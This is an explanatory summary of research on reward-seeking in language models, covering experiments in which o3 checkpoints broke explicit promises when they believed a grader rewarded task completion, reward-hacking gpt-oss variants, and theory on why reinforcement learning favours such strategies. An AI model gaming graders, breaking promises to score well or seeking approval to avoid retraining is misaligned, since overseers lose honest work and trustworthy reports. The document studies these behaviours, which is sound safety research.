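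Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, where a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. An agent in a boat-racing game famously found an unintended way to score points, but it had no concept of a reward process and so was not reward-seeking. A model could also be reward-seeking without hacking. For example, it might consider cheating on a programming test but write a proper solution because it decides a grader would notice the cheating.

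An honest model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues separated them by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
2. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
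3. They gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed them or might have recognized that it was being tested. The researchers used checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

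| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards task completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described programming style preferences. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from the documents.

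Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to hack their rewards. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But training on tasks with checkable answers doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking automatically. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result using checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after such training, but didn't find the effect.

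These experiments provide stronger evidence than the coin example that the model represents a target, because changing its belief about the grader changed what it did. They don't show how the model turned that belief into a choice. It might have compared several responses and predicted how the grader would score each one, or it might have applied a learned rule such as "do what the grader prefers". The late checkpoint often explained its choice in its chain of thought, so it may have done some of its searching there, but that isn't evidence of a hidden search within a forward pass.

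The results also don't show what the model's final objective is. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding further training that would change them. Their test can't distinguish between the two. In their account, reward-seeking can also vary with the situation, so a model might reason about graders in programming tasks and rely on ordinary habits in conversation.

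Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, explains mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which the boundary between reward-seeking and local skills is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. For every tenfold reduction in how often a model initially reasons about reward, training diversity must therefore increase by about the same factor each time to compensate.

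Both predictions resemble the 2019 argument that diverse tasks favour search, but they apply to any strategy that transfers well, including checking one's work, following instructions closely or guessing what a grader wants. The framework can also describe a trait becoming more common without specifying the computation that produces the trait. A model may seek reward without ever comparing two plans internally. The Sokoban agent does build and discard routes, but there is no sign that it represents the process that rewarded it.
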